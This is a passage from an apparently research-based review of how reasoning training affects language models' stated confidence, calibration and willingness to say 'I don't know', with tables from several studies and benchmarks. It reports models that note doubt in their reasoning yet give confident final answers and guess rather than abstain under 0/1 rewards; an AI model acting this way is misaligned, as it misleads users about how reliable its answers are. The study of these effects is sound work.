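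The evidence that R1-Distill outperforms the instruct model is stronger for ECE than for AUROC. Over five resampled sets of TriviaQA questions, R1-Distill's ECE averaged 0.051 and the instruct model's averaged 0.100, with standard deviations below 0.02. R1-Distill's AUROC averaged 0.789 and the instruct model's averaged 0.774, with standard deviations of about 0.02, so that gap could be noise. In these runs, the models always picked the most likely next token. When R1-Distill sampled its tokens at random, as is usual for reasoning models, its AUROC was slightly lower than the instruct model's on both TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to R1-Distill's wider range of confidence levels. But splitting one confidence level into several lowers AUROC only if the new levels rank the answers within it worse than chance.

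The reasoning models' advantage shifts from ECE to AUROC when models write a bare number instead of choosing a range. Yoon and colleagues tested this with four pairs of models on the two trivia sets. The reasoning model had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15. On NonambigQA, however, its ECE was worse in three of the four pairs. Two of those were near ties, but GLM-Z1 was clearly worse than GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217), although it had done better with labelled ranges.

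### Is it the training or the long answer?

Qwen3 has the same parameters whether its thinking mode is on or off, so any difference between the modes must come from what it writes before it states its confidence. When models expressed their confidence only with a phrase such as "Highly likely", turning thinking on lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

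Yoon and colleagues also tested whether instruct models could get the same benefit without further training. They prompted three instruct models with three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning about trivia questions, and the models answered in that style.

| Model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.135 | 0.714 | 0.309 | 0.658 |
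| Qwen2.5-Instruct with examples | 0.091 | 0.784 | 0.269 | 0.696 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | 0.150 | 0.631 | 0.338 | 0.573 |
| GLM-4 with examples | 0.029 | 0.796 | 0.126 | 0.715 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 0.118 | 0.712 | 0.326 | 0.670 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct with examples | 0.096 | 0.798 | 0.279 | 0.759 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

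With three examples, EXAONE-3.5-Instruct beat the reasoning model EXAONE-Deep on both metrics and both datasets, and GLM-4 roughly matched or beat GLM-Z1. Only R1-Distill kept a clear lead in ECE over its prompted counterpart. The gains from adding examples look somewhat larger than they should, because the instruct models without examples stated their confidence in a second message, which made most of their results worse. When Qwen2.5-Instruct gave its answer and confidence in one message without examples, its AUROC on NonambigQA was 0.720, higher than the 0.696 it reached with examples.

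These results suggest that much of the advantage comes from a long and hesitant chain of thought, which an instruct model can imitate. In one example, R1-Distill works out which country awards the Order of the Elephant and writes, "I'm fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure". The model can then use that sentence when it picks a confidence range. Reasoning training is still part of the explanation, since the examples the instruct model imitated came from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. But the results provide little evidence about whether rewarding correct answers improves calibration.

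### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

*Thinking Out Loud* comes closer to answering that question by comparing instruct, distilled and RL-trained models. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The RL-trained model, Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, is R1-Distill trained further on mathematics with reinforcement learning, so the difference between those two reflects the added reinforcement learning. The instruct model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, shares a base model with R1-Distill but was not its starting point.

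The researchers asked each model to reason, answer and state its confidence from 0% to 100%. The mathematics questions were the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, each attempted five times. The factual questions came from SimpleQA.

| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
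| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |

The large drop in ECE on AIME from the instruct model to the distilled model is mostly due to higher accuracy. Average confidence can be at most the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is 85% for the instruct model and 90% for the distilled one. The distilled model was therefore probably at least as confident as the instruct model, and it was right far more often. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of improvement.

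The comparison between R1-Distill and Skywork is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning improves calibration. Skywork was less accurate on AIME, which is odd for a model with extra mathematical training, and *Thinking Out Loud* does not explain why. But Skywork's ECE was lower and its AUROC much higher. Its average confidence was at most 70%, so it seems to have become less confident overall as well as better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones.

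That improvement was not general. AUROC also rose on LiveBench's logic puzzles, from 0.777 to 0.876, but it barely changed on the science questions of GPQA (0.798 to 0.790) and SuperGPQA (0.659 to 0.665). Yoon and colleagues tested the same two models and found that Skywork had a higher AUROC on four of six datasets but a lower one on the two mathematical sets. Its ECE was lower on the four multiple-choice sets and higher on the two trivia sets. Skywork's extra training was in mathematics, so its lower AUROC on the mathematical sets makes it hard to read the AIME result as a general gain in self-knowledge.

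Measured calibration also depends on how the model is asked for its confidence. When *Thinking Out Loud* requested confidence in a second message, the instruct model's ECE on AIME fell from 0.752 to 0.289, and Skywork's from 0.183 to 0.076. With the same change, the 14-billion-parameter RL-trained model, DeepCoder, fell slightly behind the distilled model it was trained from in calibration on all four reasoning benchmarks, by up to 0.03. The paper's claim that RL-trained models were the best calibrated under every prompt is therefore too strong.

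*Thinking Out Loud* also suggests that the errors remaining after distillation are harder to detect, but its AIME result is not evidence of this. One of its metrics, the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong answers, measures how well low confidence picks out errors. On AIME it fell from 0.959 for the 32-billion-parameter instruct model to 0.753 for the distilled one. However, the chance level of this metric is the share of answers that are wrong, which fell from 90% to 34%, so the distilled model was much further above chance.

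On SimpleQA, neither distillation nor reinforcement learning improved calibration at this size. ECE was calculated only on the questions each model attempted, and the instruct model declined many more than the others, which may have left it with easier ones. The researchers therefore also compared the models on questions that all three attempted, drawn from SimpleQA and FreshQA, a second factual benchmark. ECE was 0.591 for the instruct model, 0.640 for the distilled model and 0.600 for the RL-trained model. Reinforcement learning reversed most of the increase in ECE from distillation but did not improve on the instruct model.

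### RLVR without distillation

Damani and colleagues isolated the effect of RLVR more directly. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had received neither instruction tuning nor distilled reasoning traces, and trained it with GRPO and a 0/1 reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

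| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Average of six other datasets | Base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Average of six other datasets | After RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, but ECE fell by only 0.16 because average confidence also seems to have risen, from about 93% to nearly 100%. The same rise in confidence occurred on the other six datasets, but accuracy there barely changed, so ECE went up.

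The training questions may have made calibration worse. To test how the model handles missing information, Damani and colleagues removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third. With a 0/1 reward, guessing was the best policy on those questions. But their mathematics run suggests that this was not the main cause. AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.56 to 0.47, while ECE improved from 0.39 to 0.26. On other subjects, the Brier score worsened from 0.46 to 0.49.

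These experiments show that RLVR did not create an ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. They are weaker evidence that RLVR destroys this ability, because the base model's AUROC was already close to chance and the experimenters collected confidence differently from the base and trained models. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's AUROC for stated confidence started higher and fell almost to chance.

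### Why the probability of the final answer is nearly always close to 1

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer CommonsenseQA questions or classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Each training run used 500 examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write the correct option immediately. With GRPO, it reasoned first, and the reward depended on the option it chose. They read the model's confidence from the decision token, the single token that names the chosen option, such as "B" or "Unsafe".

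The results for the 8-billion-parameter model show the contrast. Neither method trained on OpenBookQA or XSTest.

| Dataset | Before training: accuracy, ECE | Supervised: accuracy, ECE | GRPO: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
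| XSTest | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model size and dataset. Yaldiz and colleagues credit most of this to higher accuracy, and the figures support this. Accuracy and ECE add up to between 97% and 100% in every case, so the models were overconfident both before and after GRPO, with confidence close to 100%.

Two further experiments explain why. In the first, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. The probability of the decision token was above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the samples, depending on the model and the dataset. They conclude that reinforcement learning had no better-calibrated responses to reinforce. More varied responses would not have been enough, though, because the 0/1 reward does not depend on the token's probability.

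In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for a different question, where it had reached a different option. For example, they replaced an argument for "Safe" with an argument for "Unsafe" from another prompt, then let the model choose again. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, and the probability of the new decision token was again close to 1. The decision token therefore copies the conclusion of the preceding text, and its probability gives almost no information about whether the reasoning is sound.

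This also limits what the comparison with supervised fine-tuning can show. The supervised models did not reason, so any uncertainty had to appear in the probability of the option, whereas the GRPO models had already chosen an option in their reasoning before they reached the decision token. The difference in ECE may come mostly from whether a model reasons before it answers, and only partly from how it was trained.

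### Three kinds of training and three uses of confidence

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, avoided this problem by training every version of their model to reason. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mixture of mathematics problems. They trained one version with supervised learning on traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, after removing traces with wrong answers, and another with GRPO and a 0/1 reward. They trained the third by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own attempts and the larger model supplies a target for each token.

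Their confidence score comes from the $k$ most likely candidates for the next token:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v} \log p(v)$$

The sum runs over those candidates, and $p(v)$ is the probability of candidate $v$. The score is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. It is 0.69 for two candidates at 0.5 each and 2.31 for candidates at 0.99 and 0.01. The score is not a probability, so ECE can't be computed for it. Li and colleagues measure how useful the score is for ranking and selecting, although they call their subject calibration.

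They tested the score before, during and after the chain of thought. Before the model wrote anything, they checked whether the score predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote over many attempts. After the attempts, they compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the 10% of attempts that had the highest average score. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

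| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised training | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Only RLVR training made the score clearly useful for choosing among finished attempts. The size of the gain is uncertain because the largest improvement was on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for more than 3 percentage points. The gain on MATH500, which has 500 problems, was smaller but more dependable, from 83.2% to 86.7%.

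Before reasoning, the RLVR model's confidence score did worst, with an average AUROC of 0.32. Li and colleagues conclude that the model is poor at judging difficulty, but the score seems to carry information about difficulty, with low confidence indicating an easier problem. Reading the score in that direction would give an average AUROC of 0.68, higher than that of on-policy distillation. The original AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so the reversed relationship is probably not due to chance.

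Li and colleagues stopped a reasoning attempt when its recent tokens had a low average score, and left it out of the final answer. The supervised model benefited most on the competition problems. Cutting the tokens to 30% of the full budget raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%, while the RLVR model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 22.9%. One reason for the RLVR model's smaller gain is that its confidence becomes informative only after it has settled on an approach.

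### Why the results conflict

Put side by side, the changes in stated and token-probability confidence look like this:

| Study | Comparison | Test | Accuracy (points) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Instruct to distilled, 32B, stated | TriviaQA | +0.9 | −0.087 | +0.013 |
| *Thinking Out Loud* | Instruct to distilled, 32B, stated | AIME | +56.0 | −0.512 | +0.118 |
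| *Thinking Out Loud* | Distilled to RL, 32B, stated | AIME | −14.4 | −0.057 | +0.115 |
| Damani and colleagues | Base to RLVR, 7B, stated | HotpotQA | +23.3 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Damani and colleagues | Base to RLVR, 7B, stated | Six other datasets | +0.6 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B to GRPO, decision token | CommonsenseQA | +3.3 | −0.020 | Not reported |

Several of the improvements in ECE came with large gains in accuracy, so they are weak evidence of better self-knowledge. Comparisons without such gains are more informative, but their results are mixed. R1-Distill on TriviaQA and Skywork on AIME had lower ECE than the models they were compared with, whereas Damani and colleagues' model became more overconfident outside HotpotQA.

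Training history is the most plausible explanation. R1-Distill was trained on traces full of doubts and second thoughts, and Skywork started from R1-Distill. Damani and colleagues' model was not trained on such traces, and its 0/1 reward gave no credit for expressing doubt. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning can preserve or sharpen a model's existing habit of hedging but does not reliably produce one. A direct test would run the same RLVR on both a distilled model and a base model, which none of these studies did. Size could also explain the difference, since the favourable results come from models with more than four times as many parameters.

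Whether the baseline is an instruct or a base model makes less difference to stated confidence than to AUROC. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the 7-billion-parameter base model were both overconfident, with the base model's average confidence at about 93%. Both leave plenty of room for improvement in ECE. The instruct model's AUROC was 0.77 on TriviaQA, while the base model's was near chance on HotpotQA.

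Test difficulty explains some of the remaining conflict. R1-Distill did well on TriviaQA, where it answered about 72% of questions correctly, and badly on SimpleQA, where it answered 7% correctly, although both test factual recall.

The findings of Yaldiz and colleagues and of Li and colleagues are compatible because the teams measured confidence at different points. Yaldiz and colleagues used the decision token, which comes after the model has reached an answer, while Li and colleagues averaged over the whole chain of thought, including places where the next step was uncertain. Li and colleagues' voting test also ranks attempts at the same problem, a skill that rewarding correct answers should encourage, whereas the AUROC figures in the table mostly compare answers to different questions. A model's confidence could identify its best attempt at a problem without separating the problems it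 gets right from those it gets wrong.

### Larger models

*Thinking Out Loud* tested the largest models in these comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). R1's stated confidence had a much lower ECE on AIME (0.136 against 0.570) and GPQA (0.082 against 0.354), and a higher AUROC on both. R1 is not a direct continuation of V3, so reinforcement learning is not the only difference between them.

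Unlike the smaller reasoning models, R1 also improved on factual questions. On those that both models attempted, accuracy was 34.6% for R1 and 27.5% for V3, and ECE was 0.317 against 0.496. The difference in accuracy can explain only about 0.07 of the ECE gap, so R1 must also have been less confident. R1 was less overconfident about obscure facts overall, but its confidence scores were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.705 against V3's 0.695). Its advantage in ECE also depended on the prompt. When the experimenters asked for confidence in a second message, R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose to 0.551, higher than V3's 0.500.

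Results for OpenAI's models agree with the main result for R1. In the 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA, the reasoning model o1 was better calibrated on the benchmark than GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. Among open models, Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration gap between reasoning and instruct models grew with model size, at least on NonambigQA. This gives some reason to expect an advantage in larger models too, but all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since changed their models and training methods.

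## Do reasoning-trained models say "I don't know" when they should?

Reasoning models usually decline to answer far fewer questions than instruct models from the same family, and most of the extra answers they give are wrong. But some recent reasoning models abstain often, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily stop models from abstaining.

Abstention can reveal problems that calibration scores miss, because many studies, including *Thinking Out Loud* in its factual tests, score only the questions that a model attempts. Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and answers the other 50 with 60% confidence. If 30 of those answers are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, whether the declined questions were too hard for the model or easy for it. Abstention also matters because few users ask for a confidence score. Unless the model declines or hedges unprompted, a wrong answer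 looks the same to them as a right one.

### Refusals before and after reasoning training

*Thinking Out Loud* counts the questions that each model left unanswered in SimpleQA and FreshQA, which have nearly 5,000 questions between them.

| Model size | Instruct | Distilled | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 480 | – | 81 |

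The 32-billion-parameter instruct model declined about half the questions, and its distilled counterpart declined fewer than 2%. At both smaller sizes, nearly all of the difference appears at distillation, before reinforcement learning. Few refusals remained by then, so these counts provide little evidence about how reinforcement learning affects a model that abstains often.

The distilled models did not start from the instruct models in the table, so they may never have learned to decline questions, rather than having lost that ability.

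Answering more questions did little for accuracy, except in R1. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered correctly was only 2 percentage points higher for the 32B distilled model than for its instruct counterpart, and slightly lower for the 14B distilled model than for its counterpart. R1 answered 29.7% correctly, compared with 21.4% for DeepSeek-V3.

### Were the instruct models too cautious?

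A model also misjudges its ability when it declines questions it could have answered, so refusing less often is a fault only when the extra answers are wrong. *Thinking Out Loud* tests whether they are by separating the questions that both reasoning and non-reasoning models answered from those that only the reasoning models answered.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy where the instruct model also answered | Accuracy where the instruct model declined | ECE where the instruct model declined |
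|---|---|---|---|
| 14B distilled | 10.5% | 2.4% | 0.718 |
| 14B RL-trained | 10.0% | 2.8% | 0.690 |
| 32B distilled | 17.5% | 3.7% | 0.717 |
| 32B RL-trained | 17.1% | 3.2% | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 11.4% | 0.371 |

On the questions that the instruct model declined, the 32B distilled model gave about 26 wrong answers for every right one. Those answers are worth having only if a wrong answer does less than 4% as much harm as a right one does good. R1 gave about eight wrong answers for every right one, which raises that threshold to 13%. Wrong answers might do that little harm in a trivia game, but not in most practical uses.

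The instruct models were also declining the right questions. The 32B distilled model was almost five times as accurate on the questions its instruct counterpart answered as on those the instruct model declined. If anything, the instruct model should have declined more, since it got only 17.4% of the shared questions right.

The prompt asked for a "best guess", so the reasoning models were following instructions when they answered, but they could still have expressed doubt by giving low confidence scores. Adding accuracy and ECE gives the 32B distilled model an average confidence of about 75% on the extra questions, of which it got 3.7% right. R1's average confidence was a little under 50%, also far above its accuracy.

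### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, even if the model doesn't know it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether models recognise that a question can't be answered as asked. One example gives a dog's prescribed dose of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but leaves out her weight.

The benchmark draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They include questions with false premises, unknown answers, missing context and outdated information. The researchers also removed the context from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. Their main metric is recall, or how often the model abstains when it should. Asking for clarification or pointing out the missing information also counts as abstaining.

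Kirichenko and colleagues compared the reasoning models R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B with the instruct models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, respectively. Abstention fell by 24% on average. It also fell on the mathematics and science problems, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Because the comparison is with the models' own starting points, it shows a real loss of abstention, which the counts in *Thinking Out Loud* could not show.

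Both reasoning models learned from other models' reasoning traces, so this comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). To isolate it, the researchers used Tülu 3, a family of open models with a checkpoint released after each training stage. Supervised training, and then training on preference data that marks some responses as better than others, mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, RLVR on mathematics and checkable instruction-following tasks, reduced abstention. The results were consistent at 8 and 70 billion parameters. This is the most direct evidence that RLVR itself weakens abstention, although Tülu 3 is not a long-reasoning model.

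A language model judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. If it made more mistakes on the reasoning models' final answers, the 24% figure could be too high or too low.

Raising s1.1's limit from 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens increased its accuracy, but abstention stayed flat on altered grade-school problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. R1-Distill showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

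The models often wrote about their uncertainty in the chain of thought and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can detect that a problem is unsolvable and still not abstain. However, models express some of this doubt out of habit. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the chain of thought as well as the final answer, it also counted more abstentions on answerable questions, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself.

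A system prompt describing when a model should abstain raised recall for both reasoning and instruct models, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. The models can therefore spot more unanswerable questions than they normally do. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that prompting solves the underlying problem.

### The "hallucination tax" and a possible remedy

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models with the PPO algorithm on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and measured refusals before and after training. Every prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

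Refusals fell for all four models after training. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 30% to 8%, and the rates of the other three models fell to 1% or less. This is consistent with the incentive to guess, since refusals earned no reward.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one. The model has to identify the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting number. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model whose training included unanswerable problems refused to answer because the starting number and the number of integers were both unknown.

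Each cell in the table gives the result of ordinary training, then the result of training with 10% unanswerable problems. SelfAware consists of factual questions without known answers, such as where all aliens are located. The GSM8K problems all have answers.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Refusals on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
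| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, 30%, to learn to refuse reliably. Larger shares could reduce accuracy. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

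The tests don't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. All the answerable test questions were mathematical and all the factual ones were unanswerable, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% could therefore reflect good judgement or indiscriminate refusal. Some over-refusal would not be surprising, because about 13% of the altered problems in a sample the researchers checked failed their test for a valid unanswerable question.

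The reward also leaves some incentive to guess, because refusing still earns 0 when a problem has an answer that the model can't find. The training therefore teaches a model to notice missing information, which is a different skill from noticing that it doesn't know an obscure fact. The refusal rates count only an exact "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that explained in other words why a problem was unsolvable would count as having failed to refuse.

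### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Introducing SimpleQA*. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might be using their reasoning to recognise when they did not know an answer.

The next generation reversed this. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, April 2025) reported that both new models hallucinated more than o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The models answered without browsing the web. If the hallucination rates are shares of all questions, as in OpenAI's later SimpleQA figures, then the share left after correct and hallucinated answers is roughly the share that each model declined to answer.

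| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

On PersonQA, o3's rate of wrong answers was double o1's, but it also got more right. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims, both accurate and inaccurate, and said that it needed more research to understand why. Whether o3's extra answers are worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives 31 for o1 and 26 for o3. If wrong answers count half as much, o1 scores 39 and o3 scores 42.5. The case for answering more was much weaker for the small reasoning models in *Thinking Out Loud*, since nearly all their extra answers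 were wrong.

OpenAI pointed out that smaller models like o4-mini know less about the world, which explains why o4-mini got fewer questions right but not why it tried to answer almost all of them. Since o1 is also a reasoning model, the increase from o1 to o3 must come from something that changed between the two models, not from reasoning training as such. OpenAI did not identify what changed.

Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 1% for its predecessor, o4-mini. It got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Abstaining more often therefore lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points and the error rate by 49. A ranking by accuracy alone would place o4-mini higher.

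### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

The most useful independent test of newer models is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in November 2025. Its questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero. The net score is reported on a scale from −100 to 100.

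Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", but unlike OpenAI, it divides wrong answers by all responses that were not right, including abstentions and partial answers. By that definition, o3's rate on SimpleQA would be 100% and GPT-5-thinking-mini's would be 33%. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, rather than how often it is wrong overall.

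In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57%, but third on net score, with 20. The newsletter karozieminski reports a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. By October, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the original test, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The shares of right and wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, except for the accuracy figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which were published directly. The calculated shares are approximate because the scores are rounded.

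| Test version | Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

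The two versions are not directly comparable, because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. Within each version, models with fairly similar accuracy differ widely in how often they guess. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. These are all reasoning models, so training a model to reason doesn't inevitably lead to heavy guessing. The scores can't show how reasoning training affected any of these models, because there are no scores for the same models without it.

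A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model running without reasoning. A model that small probably knows few of the answers and achieved this rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

Developers' own tests also separate errors from abstentions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%. It got the remaining 27% wrong, so it gave wrong answers about twice as often as it expressed uncertainty.

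## Does longer thinking correct a model's confidence or inflate it?

Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode improved its stated confidence, but more thinking may not improve it further. Studies reach opposite conclusions, partly because they make three different comparisons. Some researchers stop a single chain of thought at several points and ask for the model's confidence at each one. Others give the model the same question with a small thinking budget and then a larger one. Others compare questions on which the model wrote a lot with questions on which it wrote little.

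Comparing long traces with short ones is the least reliable way to measure how longer thinking affects confidence, because models tend to think longer on hard questions. Suppose a model spends 1,000 tokens on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then spends 8,000 tokens on each of 100 hard questions and gets 40 right. If it always states 90% confidence, it looks perfectly calibrated on the short traces and overconfident by 50 percentage points on the long ones. But if it would have solved only 20 of the hard questions with 1,000 tokens, the extra thinking reduced its overconfidence on them from 70 points to 50.

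### Confidence along a single chain of thought

Yoon and colleagues tested models on TriviaQA and NonambigQA. They stopped each model at every 10% of its chain of thought, from 0% to 100%, and made it answer immediately and state its confidence.

In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every stopping point, but its confidence rose when the model wrote that Cleisthenes had also created the Council of 500, fell when the model considered Pericles as the answer, and rose again once the model had rejected him.

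Across all questions, R1-Distill's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.150 with no chain of thought to 0.042 with the full one on TriviaQA, and from 0.359 to 0.195 on NonambigQA. AUROC rose by about 0.09 on TriviaQA and 0.13 on NonambigQA, while accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points on each, so better answers explain little of the improvement. The other reasoning models mostly showed the same steady trend. The instruct models generally showed no significant trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

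To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill's traces and had the model state its confidence again. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. In a third, the researchers cut the passage in which they had prompted the model to assess its own confidence.

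| Chain of thought | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

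Without alternatives and backtracking, ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning. AUROC held up better, falling by only 0.021 on NonambigQA, about the size of the sampling noise that Yoon and colleagues measured on TriviaQA. Straightforward reasoning therefore seems to account for much of the gain in discrimination, while alternatives and backtracking lower the stated confidence to a realistic level.

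The edit also left the model with a one-sided argument for an answer it had already chosen, so the rise in confidence is not surprising. The result shows that stated confidence depends on the doubts in the text, but it does not show that exploring those doubts exposes errors.

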